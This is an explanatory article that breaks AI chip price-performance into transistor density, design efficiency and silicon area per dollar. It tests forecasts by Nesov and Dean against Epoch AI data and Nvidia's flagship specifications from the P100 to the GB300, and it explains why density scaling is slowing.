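# AI hardware price-performance: transistor density, chip design and cost per area, projected to 2045

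## The three factors and how they multiply

AI hardware price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys in the chips that train and run AI models. It is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) per inflation-adjusted dollar of purchase price, where one operation is a single addition or multiplication. It has grown by roughly 35 to 50 per cent a year. Some of that growth comes from packing more transistors into each square millimetre of chip, and some from designs that get more computation out of each transistor. The rest depends on how many square millimetres a dollar buys.

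Separating the three factors is useful because they involve different people and face different limits. Transistor density depends on optics and materials, while computation per transistor depends on the work of chip architects. The price per square millimetre depends on factories, memory makers and how much profit the seller can make.

### Chips and the companies that make them

A transistor is a microscopic electrical switch, and circuits of many transistors can add and multiply. An accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of AI, which is largely multiplications that can run at the same time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These companies design their chips but have them made by a foundry, a firm that manufactures other firms' designs. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, nearly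 all of the world's supply comes from one foundry, TSMC in Taiwan.

TSMC prints circuit patterns with light onto a wafer, a silicon disc 300 mm across, and then cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies. The H100, Nvidia's flagship of 2022, has a single die of about 814 mm² with some 80 billion transistors. Foundries improve their methods in generations known as process nodes, with names such as N5, N3 and A16. These names no longer correspond to any length on the chip. A newer node generally means more transistors per square millimetre and a more expensive wafer.

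The buyer of an AI chip pays for memory and packaging as well as the die that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the die and hold the numbers it is working on. TSMC joins the die and memory into one module in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI says the memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip.

People use the term "Moore's law" loosely. LessWrong's *Moore's Law* traces it to Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, who observed in 1965 that the number of transistors one could cheaply put on a chip was doubling every year, and who revised this to every two years in 1975. Speed per dollar is a different quantity, and it can keep rising for a while after growth in transistor counts slows.

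Forecasters care about speed per dollar because it determines how much computation a budget buys. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on forecasting AI from hardware trends, uses it as the only hardware factor in its timeline model and multiplies it by the money spent and the efficiency of the algorithms. Chips and the computing time to run them make up 54 to 62 per cent of total spending at the leading AI companies for which Epoch AI has breakdowns. A chip's price alone is a poor guide to how much computation that money buys. Nvidia charged $5,700 for its P100 in 2016 and $34,000 for the H100 in 2022, yet the H100 did seventeen times as much computation per dollar.

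FLOP/s here means peak FLOP/s, the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never waited for data. Real training runs fall well short of this peak, often reaching about 40 per cent of it, depending on memory and the links between chips. Faster memory may therefore make a chip much more useful without raising its peak FLOP/s.

### The identity

Price-performance splits exactly into three factors:

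FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per mm²) × (FLOP/s per transistor) × (mm² per dollar)

A chip's price-performance is by definition the product of its transistor density, design efficiency (FLOP/s per transistor) and area per dollar, since the units cancel. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per mm². Its peak speed is 10^15 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, or 12,500 FLOP/s per transistor. At $34,000 for 814 mm², a dollar buys about 0.024 mm². Multiplying the three factors gives about 29 billion FLOP/s per dollar, the same as dividing the chip's speed by its price.

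The split becomes useful when the factors change over time. If density grows by a factor *a* each year, design efficiency by *b* and area per dollar by *c*, then price-performance grows by *a* × *b* × *c*. With area per dollar unchanged, annual growth of 25 per cent in density and 10 per cent in design efficiency gives 1.25 × 1.1 = 1.375, or 37.5 per cent, whereas adding the percentages gives 35. This difference compounds, so that over twenty years 1.35x a year gives about a 400-fold gain and 1.375x a year about a 580-fold one.

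The factors' logarithms add, which gives a fair way to divide the combined growth among the factors. The natural logarithm of 1.25 is 0.223 and that of 1.1 is 0.095, so in this example density accounts for 70 per cent of the growth and design for 30 per cent. A factor below one has a negative logarithm and offsets part of the others' contribution.

The number format, meaning how many bits encode each number, also affects how many operations a given area of chip can do each second, as Epoch AI explains. As a rule of thumb, halving the bits doubles the speed. By that rule, a chip that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles its FLOP/s without better transistors, and the identity would count the doubling as design efficiency. Part of the H100's seventeenfold advantage over the P100 probably arose this way. That advantage took six years to develop, which works out to 1.6x a year, while Epoch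 AI puts the usual pace at a doubling every 2.5 years, or about 1.32x a year. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, so little of this gain remains.

One way to adjust for differences in precision is to compare chips on the same number format. Another is to count bit-operations, multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that doubling the operations while halving the length of the numbers leaves the score unchanged.

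### Inside the third factor

Area per dollar looks like the price of silicon, and for AI chips that is mostly wrong. It has three parts of its own:

mm² per dollar of price = (mm² per dollar of logic silicon) × (silicon's share of production cost) × (production cost ÷ price)

Logic silicon is the die that does the arithmetic, as opposed to the memory. The foundry's prices determine the first term. Memory and packaging costs enter through silicon's share of production cost, which falls as they rise. Profit enters through the ratio of production cost to price, which equals one minus the seller's gross margin.

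For Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the successor to the H100, *Huang Isn't Planning to Wake Up a Loser*, from the investment newsletter MBI Deep Dives, cites an Epoch AI estimate that a chip costs about $5,700 to $7,300 to make and sells for $30,000 to $40,000. At the midpoints, production cost is less than a fifth of the price. The table starts from those midpoints and about 1,600 mm² of silicon, and assumes, purely for illustration, that the silicon costs $1,000. In the rows where production cost changes, the gross margin stays the same.

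| Case | mm² per dollar of silicon | Silicon's share of cost | Cost ÷ price | mm² per dollar of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.6 | 15% | 19% | 0.046 |
| Silicon at half the cost | 3.2 | 8% | 19% | 0.050 |
| Memory costs $1,000 more | 1.6 | 13% | 19% | 0.040 |
| Seller halves the price | 1.6 | 15% | 37% | 0.091 |

On these numbers, a foundry that halved its prices would raise area per dollar by only 8 per cent. A $1,000 rise in the memory bill would more than cancel that gain. A seller that halved its own price would double area per dollar with no change in technology.

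Two of the three terms are fractions that cannot exceed one. A fall in margins can raise price-performance a great deal, but only once, so a trend that lasts decades needs another source. The identity also includes the full cost of extra memory but none of its benefit, because peak FLOP/s does not depend on memory.

### Dean's estimate and the question behind it

The split used as a starting point here comes from *Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025), posted on 1 May 2025 on LessWrong, a forum much used by AI forecasters. Vladimir Nesov asked how fast AI computing power will grow in the 2030s, once spending on it stops rising. The raw speed of the largest training systems was growing about 3.55x a year, from some 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips for GPT-4 in 2022 to the 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips planned for a site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Most of that growth came from higher spending, with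 the cost of a frontier system rising 2.35x a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he did not expect unless AI had become far more capable by then.

Once budgets level off, only price-performance is left to drive growth, and Nesov put that at 1.4x a year. At that rate, according to *Slowdown After 2028*, repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take another 22 years. This estimate is very sensitive to the rate, since the same increase would take about 19 years at 1.5x a year and 29 years at 1.3x.

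Romeo Dean, who posts on the forum as romeo, objected to counting in dollars, because a price includes the chip designer's profit, which may shrink when demand slackens. He proposed counting silicon instead, by multiplying computing speed per square millimetre by the area of AI chips the world makes and the share of them that goes into one training run. For the next few years he put these at 1.35x, 1.65x and 1.5x a year, which together come close to Nesov's 3.55x. For the slower period after that, Dean expected computing power to grow 1.56x a year, from 1.3x in chip production and 1.2x in speed per square millimetre, against Nesov's 1.4x. He attributed part of the gap to profit margins, which should fall once investment slows, and acknowledged that his production figure might be too high. Nesov replied that avoidable margins make up at most about 60 per cent of a training system's cost, so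 losing them would save less than three of the 22 years.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, then asked why anyone should expect Moore's law to continue. Dean replied that, by his understanding, FLOP/s per unit of area has grown about 1.35x a year, mostly from transistor density (about 1.25x) and less from Nvidia's chip design (about 1.1x). These figures hold precision and sparsity constant. (Sparsity lets a chip skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often quote a doubled speed for it.) The reply has no clear date, but it probably dates from the last weeks of 2025, because Nesov's answer to it cites as recent an analysis of Google's TPUs that SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, published in late November of that year. In his reply, Dean also forecast that price-performance would grow about 1.4x a year through 2045 if there is no artificial general intelligence (AGI) by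 then.

Dean (2025) offered the estimate of the past as his understanding, without a calculation, in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. He takes the 1.35x from Epoch AI. It probably comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which found that the speed of 47 accelerators doubled every 2.3 years, or grew 1.35x a year. But this is growth in speed per chip, which equals growth in speed per square millimetre only if chips stay the same size. They have not, since the Blackwell B200 has about twice the silicon of the H100.

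Dean knew this and checked the figure against Nvidia's plans. He projected that the R200, from the Rubin generation that follows Blackwell, would be six times as fast as the H100 with 2.4 times the silicon area. That is 2.5 times the speed per unit of area over three years, or again about 1.35x a year. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but it depends on a projection for a chip that did not yet exist when he wrote.

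Dean's figures for individual chips fit the 1.25x and 1.1x less well. He attributed a gain of 1.7x to the R200's move from TSMC's N4 node to N3. If that is the only node change between the H100 and the R200, everything else must account for the remaining 1.47x of the 2.5x. That works out to about 1.19x per year from the node and 1.14x from the rest, which is a more even split than the one he gave later, though neither split should be treated as a measurement.

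The design figure is also a remainder. Nobody measures design efficiency directly, so it is calculated by dividing growth in speed per area by growth in density. Dividing 1.35 by 1.25 gives 1.08, which Dean rounded to 1.1. If density had grown by 1.2x a year, the remainder would have been 1.125x, and at 1.3x it would have been under 1.04x. A modest error in density growth therefore causes a large error in the smaller design figure. Dean gave no figure for how area per dollar changed in the past.

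### Accounting and causes

This kind of identity shows which factors grew and whether a forecast's factors multiply to its total. It cannot show how one factor would have changed if another had stayed constant, because the factors affect one another.

Density and silicon cost are the clearest case. For decades, each new node roughly doubled density and raised the cost of a wafer by much less, so transistors became cheaper. The economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the cost of making a transistor fell by 20 to 30 per cent a year, so a dollar of manufacturing bought 1.25 to 1.4 times as many transistors each year. The semiconductor analyst G. Dan Hutcheson argues in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law* (2025) that wafer cost per unit of area is now rising faster than density. If he is right, the higher cost of silicon more than cancels the gain in density, and transistors are becoming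 more expensive.

That would be fatal for price-performance in a product that was all silicon, but the expanded third factor suggests a milder effect on AI chips. In the illustration above, if design efficiency and margin stayed the same, a node that doubled both density and the cost of silicon would double the speed and raise production cost by 15 per cent. The real gain would be smaller, because a chip twice as fast needs more memory to supply it with data.

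Design efficiency also overlaps with density. Smaller transistors have historically switched faster, and a faster clock raises FLOP/s per transistor. The identity counts that gain as design, even though it came from manufacturing. Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* breaks down the progress differently. It fitted a model to 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that transistor size and the number of cores (the processing units on a chip) explained almost all the progress. Designers choose the number of cores, but the number of transistors available limits how many they can add.

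The identity includes money only as the price of the chip, but Todd also worried about research funding. He attributed the 1.25x annual growth in density to exponentially growing investment in semiconductor research, and he expected AI chip sales to fund most of that research from now on. If spending on AI chips levels off, as Nesov's scenario supposes, research budgets will level off too, and density growth could fall sharply just when AI compute can grow only through better price-performance. Todd thought sales of mobile phones and other devices might bring in enough money to keep transistor research growing.

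## What the record shows, and how it splits

One can calculate a historical split from published specifications and prices and compare it with Dean's, but the result depends heavily on how chip speed is measured. Between Nvidia's P100 of 2016 and its GB300 of 2025, price-performance grew by 5 per cent a year on one reasonable measure and by 74 per cent on another.

### Epoch AI's measurement

In the most thorough recent estimate, Epoch AI found that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more computing power each year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years. The figure was unchanged in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, as updated on 5 November 2026.

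The estimate covers 24 accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and the Chinese firms Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter, Epoch AI added up the computing power of all the chips sold and divided it by what buyers paid for them:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

Speed here means bit-operations per second, in whichever number format gives the chip its highest score. An H100 can do 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. At its 2025 price of $26,000, a dollar bought about 6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second. Epoch AI converted all spending to 2025 dollars with the consumer price index. Without that adjustment, growth is 45 per cent a year.

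The growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, while most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to the Blackwell generation. Blackwell's share of spending rose from zero in the third quarter of 2024 to 79 per cent in the last quarter of 2025.

The average dollar bought 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second in the first quarter and 1.4 × 10^12 in the last, an increase of only about 40 per cent a year. The 49 per cent figure is the slope of a line fitted through all twelve quarters, which is steeper because the series stayed flat before rising quickly.

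Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent, obtained by refitting the line to random resamples of the data. The interval reflects scatter between quarters but not errors in the prices. Twelve quarters with one big product change are also weak evidence for a long-run rate.

Some of the rise came from a change in which chips were bought, not from better technology. In early 2025, a tenth of the spending went to the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules and sold in China. It offered a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Its sales had fallen to almost nothing by the end of the year, which raised the average.

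### Why other estimates are lower

Epoch AI's earlier estimates mostly put growth in price-performance between 30 and 40 per cent a year. In a study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, it found that FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 per cent a year. The rate was 40 per cent for the 26 GPU models that researchers commonly used for machine learning, though the difference was within the margin of error. Rahman's *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (2024) gives its estimate in the title. Epoch AI also estimated growth of 37 per cent a year for leading data-centre GPUs.

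Weighting explains part of the gap. In the study of 470 GPUs, each model was one data point, whether it sold a thousand units or a million. The newer measure weights chips by how much buyers spend on them, so it jumps when buyers switch to a new generation, and a good chip that few people buy barely affects it.

The results also depend on which price is used. For its trend in leading data-centre hardware, Epoch AI divided the cost of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight, whereas the newer measure uses the price of the GPU module alone. Nvidia's first such server, the DGX-1, cost $129,000 according to The Register's *Inside Nvidia's Pascal-powered Tesla P100* (2016), or about $16,100 per P100. The P100 on its own cost $5,700. If the prices of the GPU and the rest of the server change at different rates, the two methods will give different growth rates as well as different levels.

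The two trends also adjust for inflation differently. The server-based trend used a producer price index for the data industry, and the newer one uses consumer prices. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* also uses consumer prices, because they show what else a buyer could have done with the money.

Number format is the hardest difference to deal with. The 470-GPU study measured speed on 32-bit numbers, so its results leave out any extra speed on shorter ones. Bit-operations are supposed to be neutral between formats. They are for the GB200, the first Blackwell chip in the sales data, which does 5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 10 × 10^15 on 4-bit ones. The GB300 has the same 8-bit speed but reaches 15 × 10^15 on 4-bit numbers, which makes its bit-operation score 50% higher in that format.

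If the GB300 were counted only at its 8-bit speed, the line through Epoch AI's twelve quarters would have a slope of about 40 per cent a year instead of 49. Whether the extra 4-bit speed deserves full credit depends on how well the work tolerates 4-bit numbers. Nvidia says its 4-bit format is nearly as accurate as 8-bit numbers for running finished models, with a difference often under 1 per cent.

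Epoch AI also found that speed per chip, regardless of price, grew 36 per cent a year for 16-bit numbers (FP16), almost exactly the pace that Dean used. This trend leaves out most of the gain from tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers in a single step, which Nvidia introduced with the V100 in 2017. Epoch AI tracks tensor-core speed separately, although its FP16 series repeats the tensor-core speed for the B200.

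Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues at MIT (2026) got a much higher figure by combining ordinary circuits and tensor cores in one series. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* covers 102 Nvidia chips released from 2007 to 2025 and uses the tensor-core speed for every chip that has one. They found that FP16 speed grew 62 per cent a year and that FP16 speed per dollar grew 41 per cent a year before adjusting for inflation. They argue that ordinary circuits and tensor cores compete for the same space on the chip, so a designer can trade one for the other.

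Pooling seems right for AI, since AI work runs almost entirely on tensor cores. But it also counts the one-time gain from inventing tensor cores as part of the growth rate.

### Nvidia's flagships, 2016 to 2025

Speeds in the table are peak values in trillions of operations per second, without sparsity. The FP32 column gives the speed of the ordinary circuits. From the V100 onwards, the other columns give the speed of the tensor cores.

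| Chip | Released | Transistors (billion) | Silicon (mm²) | FP32 | FP16 | 8-bit | 4-bit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | April 2016 | 15.3 | 610 | 9.3 | 19 | – | – | $5,700 |
| V100 | June 2017 | 21 | 815 | 16 | 120 | – | – | – |
| A100 | May 2020 | 54 | 826 | 19 | 310 | 620 | – | $15,000 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 80 | 814 | 67 | 990 | 2,000 | – | $34,000 |
| GB200 | June 2024 | 208 | 1,600 | 90 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 | $37,000 |
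| GB300 | August 2025 | 208 | 1,600 | 80 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | $42,000 |

The P100's size and transistor count come from Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016). Those for the V100, A100, H100 and Blackwell come from Nvidia's slides for the Hot Chips conference (2024), which list Blackwell's area as "more than" 1,600 mm². The speeds come from Nvidia and Epoch AI's hardware dataset. Each GB200 and GB300 row describes one GPU, made of two large dies that work as one.

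The price column is the least reliable. The P100, A100 and H100 prices are launch prices, not adjusted for inflation. The two Blackwell prices are in 2025 dollars and are derived from Epoch AI's figures for performance per dollar. For example, the GB300 has 2.33 times the performance per dollar of an H100 bought for $26,000, which implies a price of about $42,000 for its 6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second.

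### Splitting nine years of growth

Epoch AI reckons that the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the price, after inflation, which makes it about 37 times as cost-effective. The specifications bear out the 200. On 4-bit numbers, the GB300 does 60,000 trillion bit-operations per second, and on 16-bit numbers the P100 does about 300 trillion. (Nvidia also sold a slightly faster P100 for servers with its own high-speed links, which would lower the ratio to 177.)

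Transistor density, the first term in the identity, rose from 25 million per mm² in the P100 to 130 million in the GB300. That is a 5.2-fold increase over nine years, or 1.20x a year.

The GB300 has 13.6 times as many transistors as the P100 and does 200 times as many bit-operations. It therefore does 14.7 times as many bit-operations per transistor, so design efficiency grew by a factor of 1.35 a year.

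Buyers got 2.6 times as much silicon for 5.5 times the money, so area per dollar fell to 0.48 times its earlier level, or by a factor of 0.92 a year. Multiplying the annual factors for density, design and area per dollar gives the annual growth factor for price-performance, 1.20 × 1.35 × 0.92 = 1.49. In logarithms, density accounted for 46 per cent of this growth and design for 75 per cent, while the fall in area per dollar offset 21 per cent.

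The 1.49 matches Epoch AI's 49 per cent for 2023 to 2025 partly by luck. Counting the 9.4 years from April 2016 to August 2025 lowers it to 1.47x. Starting from the A100 lowers it more, because bit-operations per dollar grew only about 1.32x a year between 2020 and 2025 before adjusting for inflation, and a little more after adjusting. Starting from the P100 makes growth look faster because it was the last flagship without tensor cores.

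### The same chips on other yardsticks

The table shows the same calculation with other measures of speed and other starting points. All figures are annual growth factors, and speed per mm² is density times design efficiency.

| Yardstick | Chips compared | Density | Design efficiency | Speed per mm² | Area per dollar | Price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations, fastest format | P100 to GB300 | 1.20 | 1.57 | 1.89 | 0.92 | 1.74 |
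| Bit-operations | P100 to GB300 | 1.20 | 1.35 | 1.62 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| FP16 | P100 to GB300 | 1.20 | 1.29 | 1.55 | 0.92 | 1.43 |
| FP32, ordinary circuits | P100 to GB300 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 1.14 | 0.92 | 1.05 |
| FP16, tensor cores | V100 to GB300 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.33 | – | – |
| FP16, tensor cores | A100 to GB300 | 1.14 | 1.15 | 1.31 | – | – |
| Dean's estimate | – | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.35 | – | – |

Density and area per dollar are the same in the top four rows because they do not depend on how one counts computation, so the rows differ only in design efficiency. If one counts every operation equally, regardless of precision, design contributes far more than density. For ordinary FP32 arithmetic, design's contribution is negative, because Nvidia has given a growing part of the chip to tensor cores, which this measure does not count. For a scientist who needs 32-bit precision from ordinary circuits,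 price-performance has improved by only 5 per cent a year.

Nvidia uses the most generous count in its publicity. According to "Huang's law", a rule of thumb named after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, AI computing power per chip rose a thousandfold from 2016 to 2024. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure compares the P100's speed on 16-bit numbers with Blackwell's speed on 4-bit numbers with sparsity. Sparsity accounts for a factor of 2 and the shorter numbers for a factor of 4. The remaining factor of about 130 is the product of 2.6 times the silicon, 5.2 times the transistor density and nearly 10 times the 16-bit speed per transistor.

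Dean's split between density and design efficiency fits well when comparing chips with tensor cores. From the V100 to the GB300, at constant precision, density grew 1.22x a year and design efficiency 1.10x, very close to his 1.25x and 1.1x. This supports his split better than the calculation in his own forecast, which relied on a projected chip. Starting with the A100 instead, speed per mm² grew at almost the same rate, but the two factors contributed about equally. The evidence is therefore stronger for total growth in speed per mm² of roughly 1.3x to 1.35x a year than for how Dean divides it.

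The split shifts because design efficiency improves in jumps. The P100 did about 1,200 FP16 operations per second per transistor. Tensor cores raised that to 5,700 in the V100 in 2017, and the A100 did no better three years later. The H100 then roughly doubled the figure to 12,400, and the GB300 is slightly lower at 12,000. The average gain of 1.1x a year in the eight years after the much larger 2017 jump therefore reflects a single doubling, and it is of little use for predicting when the next will come.

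Density has risen more regularly since the V100, but the rate has fallen from about 1.38x a year between the V100 and A100 to 1.19x between the A100 and H100 and 1.10x between the H100 and GB300. Some of that last gain probably came from how Nvidia laid out the chip rather than from the foundry, because the H100 and GB300 use versions of the same TSMC process (4N and 4NP). Dean's 1.25x is a fair, if slightly high, average since 2017, but it is well above the recent pace.

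FP16 speed per transistor did not improve between the H100 and the GB300. Nvidia got its gains from denser chips, a second die and faster arithmetic on 4-bit numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because shorter numbers and additional dies are short-term solutions.

### Area per dollar

Over the nine years, the price of AI chips rose much faster than their area. The P100 cost about $7,700 in 2025 dollars, so a dollar bought 0.079 mm² of chip, compared with 0.038 mm² for the GB300. Had area per dollar stayed the same, bit-operations per dollar would have grown 1.62x a year instead of 1.49x. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's top chip rose 22.7 per cent a year from 2007 to 2025, not adjusted for inflation.

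Silicon area per dollar fell to a low of 0.024 mm² with the H100 at launch and has since partly recovered. According to Epoch AI, the H100's price fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. The GB300 has nearly twice the H100's silicon area and costs about 1.6 times the H100's 2025 price.

This recovery was a big part of the recent burst. A buyer who paid $30,000 for an H100 in early 2023 and bought a GB300 at the end of 2025 got 2.9 times as many bit-operations per dollar from the GB300. Density accounts for a factor of 1.32, design for 1.46 and area per dollar for 1.51. The design gain came entirely from 4-bit arithmetic.

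So the nine-year figure of 0.92x a year is a poor guide to the current direction of area per dollar, because it combines a steep fall up to 2022 with a partial rebound since then. Which trend continues will depend largely on how Nvidia chooses to set its prices.

### Peak speeds and uncertain prices

All these figures use the speeds on specification sheets, which chips rarely reach. Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed that, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, a chip can sustain only briefly before it gets too hot. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can reach the chip, is a bigger problem. It rose 11-fold between the P100 and the GB300, from 732 gigabytes to 8 terabytes per second, while peak bit-operations rose 200-fold. On tasks that depend mainly on moving data, a dollar's worth of hardware has improved much less than 49 per cent a year.

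Peak figures can also understate progress. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity at 8-bit precision had grown only 2.6-fold. At least for that kind of work, newer hardware delivers more than its arithmetic speed suggests.

Prices are uncertain because large buyers negotiate them in private. Nvidia typically doesn't announce official prices for its top chips, and Del Sozzo and colleagues had to leave about a third of their 102 GPUs out of the price analysis. The release prices in Epoch AI's hardware dataset exclude bulk discounts. The dataset lists the A100 at $15,000, but the sales-based estimate implies that buyers in 2023 paid about $12,500 in 2025 dollars.

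Such errors affect the growth rate less over longer periods. If the ratio between two prices is wrong by 20 per cent, the annual growth rate over nine years is off by about 2 percentage points before compounding with the other growth rates, but over the twelve quarters of Epoch AI's measurement it is off by about 7. However, the nine-year comparison uses only two chips.

Google and Amazon design their TPU and Trainium chips mainly for their own data centres, so Epoch AI uses the prices they pay their manufacturing partners. Nvidia's prices also include Nvidia's profit, which makes the chips harder to compare. On these prices, Google's TPU v6e gives about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but an outside customer would probably not get the full advantage. In the last quarter of 2025, the TPU v6e and Trainium2 made up 5 per cent of spending and 11 per cent of the computing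 power sold.

This affects the level of price-performance much more than its growth. Repeating Epoch AI's calculation with only the Nvidia chips it lists separately (the A100, H100 and H200, H20, GB200 and GB300) gives growth of about 48 per cent a year, almost the same as for all 24 chips.

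## How transistor density rises, and why it is slowing

The transistor density of Nvidia's flagship chips has grown about 1.2x a year since 2016, but only 1.10x a year since the H100. Foundries used to raise density mainly by printing everything smaller. They now rely much more on rearranging circuits and redesigning the transistor, and most of these changes raise density only once.

### Pitches and cells

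In a transistor, current flows through a short strip of silicon called the channel. Another strip, called the gate, crosses the channel and turns the current on or off. Metal wires above the transistors join them into circuits. The gate pitch is the distance from one gate to the next, and the metal pitch is the distance from one wire to the next.

Chip designers usually build circuits from standard cells rather than placing transistors one at a time. Standard cells are small ready-made circuits that all have the same height so that they fit together in rows. Engineers measure a cell's width in gate pitches and its height by how many parallel wires fit across it.

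On a 5 nm-class node, gates are roughly 50 nm apart and wires roughly 30 nm apart. A cell six wires tall is therefore 180 nm high. A NAND gate, a basic logic circuit with four transistors, is three gate pitches wide, or 150 nm. It covers 27,000 nm², which gives a density of 148 million transistors per mm². Reducing both pitches by 10 per cent would raise that to 183 million. Cutting the cell's height from six wires to five would instead raise it to 178 million, without printing finer features. Real chips are well below these densities (the H100 has 98 million per mm²) because fast circuits use larger cells and the wiring leaves gaps.

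Finer pitches have become hard to achieve. Today's EUV machines cannot reliably print wires much less than 30 nm apart in one exposure, so closer spacing requires several exposures or the newer High-NA machines. Thinner wires also have higher resistance, and a very short gate cannot fully shut off the current.

The LessWrong post *the pace of progress 4 years later*, which looks back at predictions from late 2021, compares two editions of the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a long-range forecast by chip engineers. The earlier edition forecast a half-pitch (half the distance between neighbouring lines) of 8 nm in 2028, and the newer one moves that to 2033. The roadmap attributes the slowdown partly to advanced packaging and to design-technology co-optimisation, in which a foundry adjusts the manufacturing process and the cell layouts together. The post leaves open whether shrinking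 has reached a limit or engineers keep finding easier gains elsewhere.

TSMC's A14 node, due in 2028, gets its density gain from both a new cell architecture and smaller metal features, with a tighter metal pitch and a smaller minimum metal area (Rajendiran, 2026, *The Shift to System-Level AI Drives Next-Generation Silicon*).

### New transistors and power from behind

Shorter cells need transistors that carry enough current in less space, so foundries have changed the transistor's shape twice. In the older planar design, the gate covers the channel only from above, and current leaks underneath when the channel is very short. The FinFET, which TSMC introduced with its 16 nm generation, turns the channel into an upright fin with the gate on three sides. This reduces leakage, but each fin carries a fixed amount of current, so a stronger transistor needs several fins side by side, which makes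 the cell taller. Designers shortened cells by removing fins until very few could still be removed.

A nanosheet transistor, also called a "gate-all-around" transistor, has several thin horizontal sheets stacked vertically, with the gate surrounding each one. Stacking adds current without using more area, and designers can vary the width of the sheets. Silicon Semiconductor's *Unleashing the intelligence revolution* (2026) reports that TSMC's first nanosheet node, N2, entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. An abstract on TSMC's *Logic* research page puts N2's chip density at more than 1.15 times that of the 3 nm generation.

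Most of N2's improvement comes from its nanosheet transistors and from NanoFlex, which lets designers mix short, dense cells with taller, faster ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC shares deep-dive details about its cutting edge 2nm process node* (2024). SemiAnalysis notes that new materials drove the performance gains, while one critical layer needed fewer EUV masks than before. The 15 per cent gain required a new kind of transistor. Nanosheets are harder and more expensive to make than FinFETs, as Lapedus points out in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

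Backside power delivery moves a chip's power lines to the back of the wafer. In a conventional chip, these wide lines share the front metal layers with the signal wires and take up room in every row of cells. Moving them leaves more room for signals and allows smaller cells at the same pitch. TSMC's A16 node is essentially N2P, an enhanced N2, with power connected directly to the transistors from behind. VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026) summarises a TSMC paper that reports a density gain of 8 to 10 per cent, along with either 8 to 10 per cent more speed or 15 to 20 per cent less power.

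A foundry can move the power lines to the back of the chip only once. After that, the back has to shrink along with the front, as TSMC's Kevin Zhang explained when describing the step from A16 to its successor, A12.

### Memory that barely shrinks

Every processor contains SRAM, fast memory that holds data close to the arithmetic units. An SRAM cell stores one bit in six transistors. Engineers already pack these transistors more tightly than ordinary logic, so the methods that shorten logic cells save little space in SRAM. The transistors are also close to the smallest usable size and have to match one another. Making them smaller increases random differences between them, which can make cells fail, and even rare failures matter in a memory of hundreds of millions of bits.

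Analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages, shrink even less. They include parts of the links that carry data on and off the chip. Their size depends mostly on the voltages they handle and the noise they can tolerate.

WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the SRAM cell in TSMC's N3E node was exactly as large as in N5, at 0.021 µm². The first version of N3 had made it only 5 per cent smaller. To show the effect, it took a hypothetical chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 per cent of them in SRAM, and estimated its size on three nodes:

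| Node | Chip area (mm²) | SRAM area (mm²) | SRAM's share of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| N16 | 255 | 45 | 18% |
| N5 | 56 | 12.6 | 22% |
| N3 | 44 | 12.6 | 29% |

TSMC's 16 nm generation entered volume production in 2015, N5 in 2020 and N3 at the end of 2022. The density of this imaginary chip therefore grew about 1.35x a year from 16 nm to N5 and 1.10x a year from N5 to N3. Including analog circuits, which this example leaves out, would lower both figures.

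The SRAM cell did not shrink at N2 either. Tom's Hardware's early report, *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, put the cell's area at 0.0175 µm², but IEEE Spectrum's *Intel, Synopsys, TSMC All Unveil Record Memory Densities* (2025) gives 0.021 µm², the same as N5's. N2 still fits 12 per cent more SRAM into a given area than its predecessor, reaching 38.1 megabits per mm², because TSMC shrank the circuits around the cells.

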